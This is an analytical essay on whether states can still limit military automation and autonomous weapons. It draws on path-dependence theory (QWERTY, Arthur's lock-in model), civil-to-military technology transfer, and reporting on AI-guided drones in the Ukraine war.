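# Path dependence in military automation and states' remaining choices to limit it

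## Military automation and the argument that the choices are already made

Military automation is the use of machines for tasks in war that people used to perform, from navigation to choosing a target. Much of it is uncontroversial. By 2012 some military drones could land themselves and one controller could run many of them at once, as the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) noted in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. Dispute begins where machines take over part of the decision to use force. Much of the software behind that change comes from civilian industry, and many officials and scholars have concluded that states can no longer do much about it.

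Some writers use "automation" more narrowly. Anderson and Waxman reserve it for robots that execute pre-programmed actions in a controlled environment, and use "autonomy" for robots that can generate new actions as their surroundings change. The wider sense is more useful for policy because it lets us compare an old gun and a new drone by the tasks they have taken over, regardless of how sophisticated they are.

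### A gun, a drone and a ranked list

A close-in weapon system is a fast-firing gun with its own radar, which a warship carries as its last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, the system detects an incoming object, tracks it, compares its flight with preset criteria and fires if the criteria are met. Sailors monitor the gun and can stop it, but they do not approve each burst because people decide too slowly to counter several fast missiles at once. The system automates every step from detection to firing, but only against a narrow class of targets.

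An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same wording in *Frequently asked questions*, its guide to military AI. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ship's gun in automatic mode meets it. Autonomous weapons are therefore one part of military automation, and they are older than the public debate suggests. When Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban in 2012, they cited close-in guns as forerunners of the weapons they feared, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

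A drone that finishes its attack without a radio link is a harder case. A pilot steers it by radio until the enemy jams the signal, and onboard software then takes over. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it until impact, a person selected the target. If the link fails before anyone has marked a target and the software searches the area for whatever resembles a tank, the machine selected it. The two flights may look identical from the ground, and one drone may be capable of both. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) observe in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission requires. Their list of systems in service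 includes Russia's Lancet, which reportedly has AI-based targeting and which Russian forces have used widely in Ukraine.

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva through a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. In a September 2026 session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair explained that the test in the revised wording is what a system "is capable of", regardless of the designer's purpose or the system's primary function. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular enemy formation,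 from a class of objects within which the machine picks targets. A system that picks its own targets falls within the description.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information, including possible targets, to help a person make decisions. It might combine drone video with intercepted signals, compare the result with known patterns of enemy activity, and put the most likely targets at the top of an analyst's screen. The political scientist Marijn Hoijtink recounts how the American Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot programme to automate object detection with computer vision, and was supporting Ukrainian operations against Russia by 2024 (in Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, *Myth, Power, and Agency*, 2025).

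The three systems differ in what happens if the person at the console does nothing. The gun in automatic mode still fires, and the drone still strikes once its software has control, but the ranked list leads to no deaths unless someone acts on it. This distinction weakens when an analyst approves whatever is at the top of the list, and the ICRC counts over-reliance on the software's output among the main risks of decision support. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, accordingly proposes constraints on how armed forces design and use such software, so that people keep making the legal judgements about force.

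Governments and campaigners still argue over the definition of an autonomous weapon. A ban with a wide definition would threaten weapons that armed forces already rely on, while a narrow definition would let a state sign a ban and give up nothing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics of the American definition say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A rival definition counts only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations, which excludes nearly everything now in service. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, saw the same dispute in Geneva in 2016. His *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) reports that the British delegation reserved "autonomy" for machines with near-human abilities, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots applied it to any task that a machine performs without immediate human intervention. Tan (2026),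 in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that the disagreement continues.

### Who decides, and under which rules

Defence ministries decide what to fund, buy and deploy, and they write the doctrine that tells units how to use it. In December 2026, for example, Pentagon leaders set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Procurement matters as much as doctrine. In a note for a Geneva side event, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and machines are to interact and lawyers carry out their reviews.

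Military and civilian legal advisers tell ministries which weapons they may acquire and commanders which attacks they may launch. They have sometimes said no. For example, Anderson and Waxman record that American military lawyers rejected blinding lasers. Diplomats negotiate the limits that states accept together.

All of them work under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules recur in discussions of autonomy. Distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets and never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. These duties bind states and people. Khachatryan, writing on accountability in armed forces, points out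 that an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot be brought before a court, so commanders, policymakers and legal advisers have to build the law's existing obligations into everyday procedure.

In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether international law permits a weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. Other states, including Türkiye, maintain that they review weapons only according to their own obligations.

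The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that most others support. In November 2026 they extended the expert group's work by two years without deciding whether the outcome will be binding, according to Anews. Much of the negotiation concerns human control, the degree to which people understand, direct and can stop a system's use of force. States dispute how much human control the law requires.

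### The argument in four premises

Governments therefore have plenty of formal authority over these weapons, but a widespread argument holds that they have little left to decide with it. The broadest form of this argument is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. The version that matters in debates on weapons is narrower and harder to dismiss, because it rests on familiar pressures such as cost and the fear of rivals. This narrower version has four premises.

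1. Companies and universities develop the technology that makes weapons autonomous mainly for civilian use.
2. The technology passes into armed forces without any government deciding that it should.
3. Once it is in use, it is costly to withdraw.
4. A state that abstains alone loses, and nobody can check whether other states keep to joint limits.

*Conclusion: policymakers and legal advisers settle only details, and arms control has little left to limit.*

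If military automation has civilian origins, states lose the most obvious point of control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many military systems already rely on models and tools from civilian research, and that the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI is unusually small. To prevent the development of such technology, a ministry would have to restrict university laboratories and commercial software as well as its own weapons programmes.

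Anderson and Waxman illustrate how autonomy might arrive without a decision to adopt it. They imagine small armed robots that scout ahead of peacekeepers in a city full of snipers. At first, a robot recognises the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who chooses whether to shoot. In the next version, the robot begins the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Then the enemy learns to jam the radio link, so the engineers remove it. Each change addresses a practical problem and looks like a small step from the previous version, and no minister ever orders an autonomous weapon to be built.

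Withdrawing a system becomes harder once it is in service, because soldiers train on it, other equipment comes to depend on it, and the people who could do the task by hand move on. Economists and political scientists study such sequences as path dependence, a process in which earlier steps make some later options easier and others harder, though they disagree about how strictly to define it. The switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing one system or practice with another. Lock-in is the stage at which that cost is higher than decision-makers will accept. Anderson and Waxman warn of something close to lock-in, in which weapons designs become "hardened" in a particular path.

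The last premise concerns other states and combines two claims. The first is that restraint by a single state is dangerous. The Pentagon makes a version of this claim in its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. It writes that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The second claim is that states cannot escape the danger by agreeing on limits, because they would be unable to verify that the others were complying. Wallach explains that the difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code or a switch, which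 inspectors would struggle to find and the owner could restore after they left.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Civilian origin and gradual adoption explain how autonomy reaches armed forces, but a state could still remove it later if doing so were easy. High switching costs explain why a state might keep a system it regrets, but governments sometimes accept such costs, and do so more readily when their rivals accept them too. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody can check whether states are keeping to joint limits. If states could verify one another's restraint, they could still withdraw together despite high switching costs.

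Few people defend every step of the argument, but many defend some of them. Anderson and Waxman come closest to defending it all. They call lethal autonomous machines inevitable, though incremental, and consider prohibitory treaties unworkable, but they want the United States to shape the norms early, before designs and expectations become fixed. O'Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, call the spread of these weapons inevitable because the technology is available and some users benefit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings in which William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar argument about civilian AI, testifying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Some critics of autonomous weapons accept several of the premises. Wallach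 grants that civilian technology makes these weapons easy to assemble and that inspection would be extremely difficult, but he still supports a ban. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), thinks that constant iteration and the dominance of private producers make military AI very hard to govern. Others reject the conclusion. Csernatoni and colleagues, Schwarz among them, attribute AI's "apparent inevitability" to mythmaking that serves states and technology companies. Frank Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), concedes that the military value of autonomy is hard to forgo but judges binding regulation feasible. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the historian Alex Roland denied in *War and Technology* (2016) that the development of military technologies is inevitable. Jon Lindsay, in *War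 Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), argues that military AI works only where suitable institutions support it, so the technology alone cannot determine who adopts it or how.

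## What path dependence is, and what it is not

The claim that automation is hard to withdraw draws on a theory that economists first developed by studying typewriters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) defined a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which much earlier events, including chance ones, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. He argued that a market can settle on one of several possible outcomes because of the order in which people happened to act, and can stay there after the original reasons have gone. The slogan "history matters" is too loose a summary of this argument, since almost everyone accepts that the past affects the present.

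### How a keyboard outlived its reasons

David's example was the QWERTY layout. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error until the bars clashed less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. Sales were poor, and by David's estimate the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and some came with a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

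QWERTY won anyway by the mid-1890s, and David traces the result to touch typing, which its inventors developed on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter became worth more to an office that could find typists trained on its layout, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each QWERTY machine sold gave typists a reason to learn the layout, and each typist who learned it gave offices a reason to buy the machine, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Finally, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. People's training can therefore hold a system in place even when the equipment is easy to alter, so a ministry that describes its software as replaceable may still find the system hard to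 change.

### Arthur's model in numbers

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist Arthur (1989), showed how a path-dependent process can run without anyone behaving foolishly. The numbers here are invented and match an illustration in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field by the economic historian Puffert.

Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose one immediately. Half the buyers are type R, who value A at 10 and B at 8, and the rest are type S, who value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer, because makers learn from experience and users can share parts and skills.

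At first R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B. Each type is equally likely to arrive next, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random. Suppose chance brings a run of R buyers. An S buyer now gets 8 from A plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A, and 10 from B plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of B. A is the better buy once 0.1 times its lead exceeds 2, which first happens at a lead of 21. From then on everyone chooses A, and each purchase widens the gap. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. A fair random walk takes 21 × 21 = 441 steps on average to reach either plus or minus 21, so one technology captures the market after an average of 441 adoptions, but nobody can predict which one.

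| Lead of A over B | Choice of a type S buyer | Chance that A captures the market | Subsidy needed to win a type S buyer back to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 50% | none |
| 10 | B | 74% | none |
| 20 | B (values tie, so the buyer keeps to the favourite) | 98% | none |
| 21 | A | 100% | more than 0.1 |
| 100 | A | 100% | more than 8 |
| 1,000 | A | 100% | more than 98 |

To win back the S buyers, the subsidy has to exceed 0.1 times the lead, minus 2. R buyers would still choose A. To erase the lead, a government would have to win over both types. If it paid each buyer the smallest sum that changed the decision, its total spending would grow roughly with the square of the lead, from about 515 on average for a lead of 100 to about 50,000 for a lead of 1,000.

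Acting early is far cheaper. From an even start, a government that favoured B would need to pay only the R buyers among the first 21 customers, at an average total cost of about 10.5. After that, everyone would buy B without payment. In an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset. He also recognised the difficulty, known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma, that governments have the most influence when they know least about which option deserves their support.

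Chance alone does not produce this result. If each adoption made a technology less attractive, as hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites, buyers would drift back to whichever option was behind, and the market would divide about evenly whatever order they arrived in. Evidence that a military technology spread through a series of accidents therefore does not show whether its use is self-reinforcing.

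### Increasing returns in politics

Arthur's buyers act separately in a market, whereas ministries work through laws, budgets and organisations. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) applied Arthur's idea to politics, drawing on his four sources of increasing returns. Large set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have already paid for. Learning makes experienced users better at operating and improving a system. Coordination makes an option more valuable when others choose it too. Under adaptive expectations, people back the option they expect to prevail, which helps it prevail.

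All four have plausible military counterparts. An air force that has built a drone factory spreads the factory's cost over every extra drone, and its crews get better with practice. Allies gain if their aircraft can exchange target data in one format. A supplier that expects ministries to buy autonomous drones will hire engineers for them and neglect the alternatives, whether or not any ministry has decided to buy them.

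Pierson thinks the effect is often stronger in politics than in markets. Politicians have short time horizons, and those in power can change the rules in their own favour. Institutions are usually designed to be hard to change, and no price shows voters that a policy has become inferior. As a result, Pierson argues, some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a government has introduced them. However, a single ministry can coordinate a switch more easily than a crowd of typists and offices, because it can order all its units to switch on the same day. Coordination is much harder among allies, who have to agree.

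### The objection: most bad outcomes would not last

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that this shows anything wrong with the result. They divide path dependence into three degrees to make the point.

- In first-degree path dependence, the starting point affects the outcome and does no harm. Someone who first parts their hair on the left may do so for life, and loses nothing by it.
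- In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but they could not have known better when they chose.
- In third-degree path dependence, they could have known better. A feasible and preferable arrangement existed, and they failed to take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers on the subject gather evidence for the two weaker degrees and then draw conclusions that only the third would support. They think the third is rare because an avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. In Arthur's example, every buyer gets 10 from technology A at first and 4 from B, but B improves by 0.3 with each adoption and A by only 0.1. Each buyer in turn prefers A, although B would be worth more after thirty adoptions. But a company that owned B and understood its prospects could give the first twenty buyers discounts worth about 63 in total, after which buyers would choose B without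 a discount, and it could recover the money from later customers. A would therefore win only if the people who knew that B was better failed to act on it.

The keyboard is weaker evidence than it first seemed. David cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the gains from the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis, in an earlier article, showed that these experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. On either figure, retraining may well cost more than it returns. A laboratory study by Hossain and Morgan (2009), quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. This is a useful check on the theory, but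 a short experiment cannot reproduce twenty years of training and procurement.

Other evidence supports David's account of how QWERTY won. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and concluded that specific historical circumstances strongly influenced its development. Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about independent typing teachers. QWERTY's early success could therefore be path dependent even if it makes sense to keep it today.

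David replied more fully in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), objecting that the three degrees grade outcomes by their efficiency, while path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also thought the critics had defined the serious case so narrowly that it would almost never occur, since rational people would seldom stay where they were if everybody would gain from moving even after paying all the costs. But a wiser first choice might have avoided those costs. David uses "lock-in" for a stable state that a system cannot leave without some outside force or shock.

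Nationalisation was such a force for British coal wagons, which stayed small and antiquated until the middle of the twentieth century. The economic historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The railways could not make that saving on their own, because collieries owned many of the wagons and regulations obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The small wagons were replaced only after the state had nationalised both industries. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended them as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, where the lock-in between a market and a technology ends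 when a further influence, such as politics, disturbs both.

The critics are right that only third-degree path dependence, a bad outcome that was avoidable at the time, justifies blame for past choices. A lawyer who argues that a ministry should never have bought a targeting system has to show what officials could have known when they signed the contract. But a government deciding whether to keep the system can weigh its future benefits and drawbacks without finding anyone at fault.

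The market remedy is also less reassuring for weapons than for video recorders. A company with a better product profits by persuading customers to buy it, so the remedy works on losses that customers feel. Civilians who live near a target are not customers, so if a system serves its buyer well but puts them in more danger, no supplier earns more by fixing it. The correction has to come from law or policy.

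### Determinism, momentum and plain good choices

Path dependence is easily confused with technological determinism, but the two are nearly opposites at the start of a process. Strict determinism holds that history would have produced the same technology whatever the order of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* also describes a weaker determinism, in which society influences technology but technology remains the main driver. In Arthur's model, a different order of buyers produces a different winner. Citing path dependence as proof that autonomous weapons were bound to come therefore misreads the theory. Alex Roland's image of an open door, described in the same paper, fits the theory better. Inventors open the door, and people still decide whether to go through. Arthur's model adds that going back may become harder with every step.

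Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, offered an explanation between these two in his essay on technological momentum for *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994). He argued that society shapes a technological system most while the system is young, and that large, mature systems do more to shape society. *Momentum*, by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, describes how this happens. Large companies buy up suppliers and try to control their workers' unions, and the organisation's culture grows up around the system. Once managers have made and carried out the basic decisions, the system tends to continue in the same direction.

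Momentum can build without the chance events or rival options that matter in Arthur's model. A navy's shipbuilding programme might have momentum just because thousands of jobs depend on the yards. Momentum can also be resisted. In an interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes rejected the idea that technology is a juggernaut and recalled how small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for years.

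Some technologies last because they were good choices and still are. The automated close-in gun on warships is an example, since missiles still move too fast for sailors to stop by hand. A navy with no such guns, trained crews or existing contracts would probably buy one today, so no early accident is needed to explain the gun's long service. One test is whether decision-makers with today's knowledge and none of the inherited costs would make the same choice. If they would, those costs are not what keeps the system in service.

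### Missile guidance as a military test

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines these possibilities through the history of how nuclear missiles became accurate, a development that looked inevitable. Most of these missiles use inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's motion and a computer works out its position without outside signals. In the late 1940s some physicists, including George Gamow, doubted that the method could work over long distances. The engineer Charles Stark Draper and his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology persisted and found sponsors in the armed forces.

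Radio was a real alternative to inertial guidance, and early versions of the American Atlas missile flew with the help of radio commands from the ground. The Air Force then moved to fully inertial guidance, largely because an enemy could jam the signals or destroy the ground stations. That looks like a good choice that most armed forces would make again. The same pressure now leads drone makers to have onboard software handle more of the attack.

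The pursuit of ever greater accuracy is a better candidate for path dependence. The US Navy's first Polaris submarine missiles had to threaten cities, which required only moderate accuracy. Destroying Soviet missiles in hardened silos required much more, and officers and officials long disputed whether submarines should be able to do so. Trident II, a submarine missile with that ability, entered service in 1990. MacKenzie concludes that accuracy improved because laboratories, companies and military organisations that wanted it worked towards it and could win support for it. Their expectations were also partly self-fulfilling, because engineers who believed that accuracy would keep improving designed for it and sponsors paid for it. Pierson calls this mechanism adaptive expectations. Airlines, by contrast, were satisfied with a moderately accurate inertial navigator and wanted it to be cheaper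 and more reliable, so makers worked on that.

The case is good evidence against determinism, since similar instruments developed in different directions for different customers. It is weaker evidence of lock-in, because neither superpower gave up its accurate missiles, so we cannot know from this history what giving them up would have cost. Fear of a rival can also keep a weapon in service even when its use brings no increasing returns, so arms-race pressure should be tested as a separate explanation.

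### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence together would show path dependence in military automation.

For an outcome to be path dependent, there must have been a real alternative at the start, one that could have done the job with the knowledge and money then available. Armed forces that face jamming can give a drone software to finish its attack, or they can steer it through a long fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect. Both sides in Ukraine have flown cable-guided drones. The cable limits range and can snag, but a pilot keeps control throughout. If procurement records showed that a ministry had tested both and chose software because a supplier happened to have it ready, a different sequence of events could plausibly have led to a different choice. If every force that tried cables abandoned them for the same technical reason, the sequence had little effect on the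 outcome.

Returns must also grow with use. Evidence would include recognition software that improves because units send back combat footage, or a data format that gains value with each ally that adopts it. Rapid improvement is not enough, because Arthur's model excludes gains that come merely with time. Many gains in military AI may be of that kind, since civilian research would produce them even if armies bought nothing. An armed force that waited could then adopt the better software later, having lost mainly its own experience. The more military systems depend on civilian progress, the less early military adoption contributes to their improvement, and the weaker this reason for claiming that states cannot hold back.

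Path dependence requires that the cost of leaving a system be measurable and exceed what the force would have spent on ordinary replacement. Puffert, for example, reports an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railway tracks to the gauge that most of Europe uses, a price that has so far ruled out conversion. A military estimate would have to include retraining, changes to connected equipment, and lost performance during the changeover. The best source is attempted withdrawals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's language model Claude, because they show actual expenses and delays rather than a supplier's forecast. The cost also depends on timing. If a force drops a system at the end of its service life, and crews and connected equipment adapt at little expense, the force was keeping the system only because it had not yet worn out.

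## How civilian digital technology passes into weapons

The first two premises depend on civil-to-military transfer, in which armed forces adopt products, software or skills first developed for civilian markets. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) compared universities, government laboratories and companies for SIPRI and concluded that civilian industry led the field, above all internet companies and carmakers. At the time, the five largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research, less than half of what a company such as Microsoft or Toyota spent.

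Boulanin also found that civilian and military work usually diverge late, when engineers develop a product for a particular user. Basic research into how computers interpret images is much the same whoever pays for it, which is why diplomats call such technology dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. But a household wants a cheap, simple robot, while an army wants one that keeps working on unfamiliar ground when an enemy tries to deceive it. Boulanin therefore advised states that want to regulate autonomous weapons to concentrate on development, because controlling basic research would be difficult and could harm civilian innovation.

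### Ordinary parts in an attack drone

Most parts of a small armed drone that flies and aims by itself have a civilian market, with the warhead the only exception. An autopilot reads the motion sensors and keeps the aircraft level and on course, and hobbyists have published free autopilot software since the late 2000s. A camera films the ground, and a small computer runs software that developers have trained on thousands of pictures to recognize a class of object, such as trucks. Boulanin explains that the smartphone industry made the batteries, chips and sensors small and cheap.

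Ukrainian military intelligence has described one Russian drone, the V2U, in detail. It contains a computer module from the American chipmaker Nvidia, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese motors and batteries, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

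That method of navigation began as military technology. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used it in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile also uses it, with a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a type of processor once used in office computers. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the job, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts its price at about $100. Civilian industry made computers small and cheap enough for armed forces to put this old military method into thousands of expendable aircraft.

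### How jamming created demand for onboard guidance

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video and needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive the video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Its effect is strongest near whatever it protects, so the links tend to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs them most. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, says in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* ("The last 500 metres of the war") that a drone may fly tens of kilometres without trouble and then fail at the end because the video freezes or arrives too late for the pilot to react.

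Once the pilot has marked a target, onboard guidance holds the drone on it without a link. Jamming of satellite navigation created a similar need earlier in the flight, and image matching meets it.

Many units have turned to fibre-optic cable instead. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Other forces may differ, but the figure shows that armies had an alternative to software for coping with jamming.

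At long range there are fewer options, because no drone can trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres. Molfar and AIN point out that hitting moving targets far behind the front requires either a communications network, such as a satellite constellation or a chain of relays, or a weapon that finds the targets itself. They think this is why Russia is pursuing full autonomy. Ukraine has moved in the same direction. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes says that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them.

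The clearest reported case of software choosing a target is a Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and its software had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the about six aircraft in its group was transmitting. The drone's Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so investigators could view the stored terrain images and examine code that, they said, showed what the drone was trained to attack.

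The evidence is substantial, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the article does not show the one that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are first victims") adds that a drone on a pre-programmed route might also have no antenna, so the conclusion depends mainly on the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the reporters that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of its kind. Nvidia said the module is a civilian product for students, developers and start-ups. The company does not sell it in Russia, but intermediaries do.

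### What the figures measure

Most public figures on the drone war come from Ukraine's defence ministry, which counts hits through a bonus scheme. Units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on drones and other equipment in a state-run online marketplace (Military Times, *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones*, 2026). The scheme yields unusually detailed data, but it also gives units a reason to film and claim as many hits as they can. Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, reports the ministry's later totals. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a higher share than Military Times does, citing Mykhailo Fedorov, who resigned as defence minister in July. Charter 97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), which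 relays an article in The Times, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) cover production plans. The main source on onboard guidance is Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), which reports a test by the ministry and Brave1, the state defence innovation agency that also runs the marketplace.

| Measure | Figure | Source | Main weakness |
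|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits in 2025 | 819,737 | Military Times | Units earn rewards for the hits they record |
| Monthly hits in 2026 | 105,800 in January, 200,218 in June | Hodunova | Better recording may explain part of the rise |
| Drones' share of results | over 80% of targets destroyed (2025), about 90% of targets struck (July 2026), over 95% of strikes (September 2026) | Military Times, Hodunova, Thomas | The three figures measure different things |
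| Ukrainian output planned for 2026 | 7 million drones, over 65% of them FPV | Charter 97 | A plan, not a count of deliveries |
| Long-range drones made per day | about 300, with 1,000 planned | Militarnyi | An average and a target |
| Price of the onboard computer | from about $100 to several hundred dollars | Kryzhanivska, Meduza | Leaves out the aircraft and the cost of training the software |
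| Hits with onboard guidance | 6 of 7 makers hit a moving vehicle in at least 2 of 3 attempts | Censor.NET | A trial, with no comparison against human pilots |
| Growth in AI-guided hits | tenfold since the start of 2026 | Censor.NET | The ministry gives no starting number |

Drones' share of results is easy to overstate. Military Times cites Western analysts who found that drones cannot hold ground and work best together with artillery, so other weapons may have exposed a target that a drone finished off.

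The guidance test is weak evidence of accuracy in combat. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. With only three attempts, luck matters a great deal. A drone that hit its target half the time would pass half the time, and if all seven makers' drones hit 70 per cent of the time, five or six would pass on average. The result therefore fits a wide range of true hit rates, and an enemy who jams, hides and uses decoys would probably lower them.

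The tenfold rise also does not show what share of hits used onboard guidance. Total monthly hits nearly doubled between January and June, so the AI-guided share may have risen about fivefold over the year, for example from 1 to 5 per cent or from 10 to 50 per cent. The figure covers guidance in general, and in most cases a person has already chosen the target. None of these sources gives the share of drones that choose their own targets.

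### Commercial models and cloud services

Civilian technology enters intelligence platforms mainly as a service. A cloud company rents out storage and computing power, and for secret work it runs data centres that are cut off from the public internet. Another company supplies the decision-support system, and developers connect commercial AI models to it. An image model might mark vehicles in video, while a language model summarises reports and answers an analyst's questions. An analyst then checks the results and passes possible targets to a commander.

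These tools have civilian origins. In 2016 Boulanin noted that the software Google, Baidu and Facebook were developing to sort pictures and videos on the web differed little from what armed forces wanted for surveillance footage. Project Maven began to apply such software in 2017. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI.

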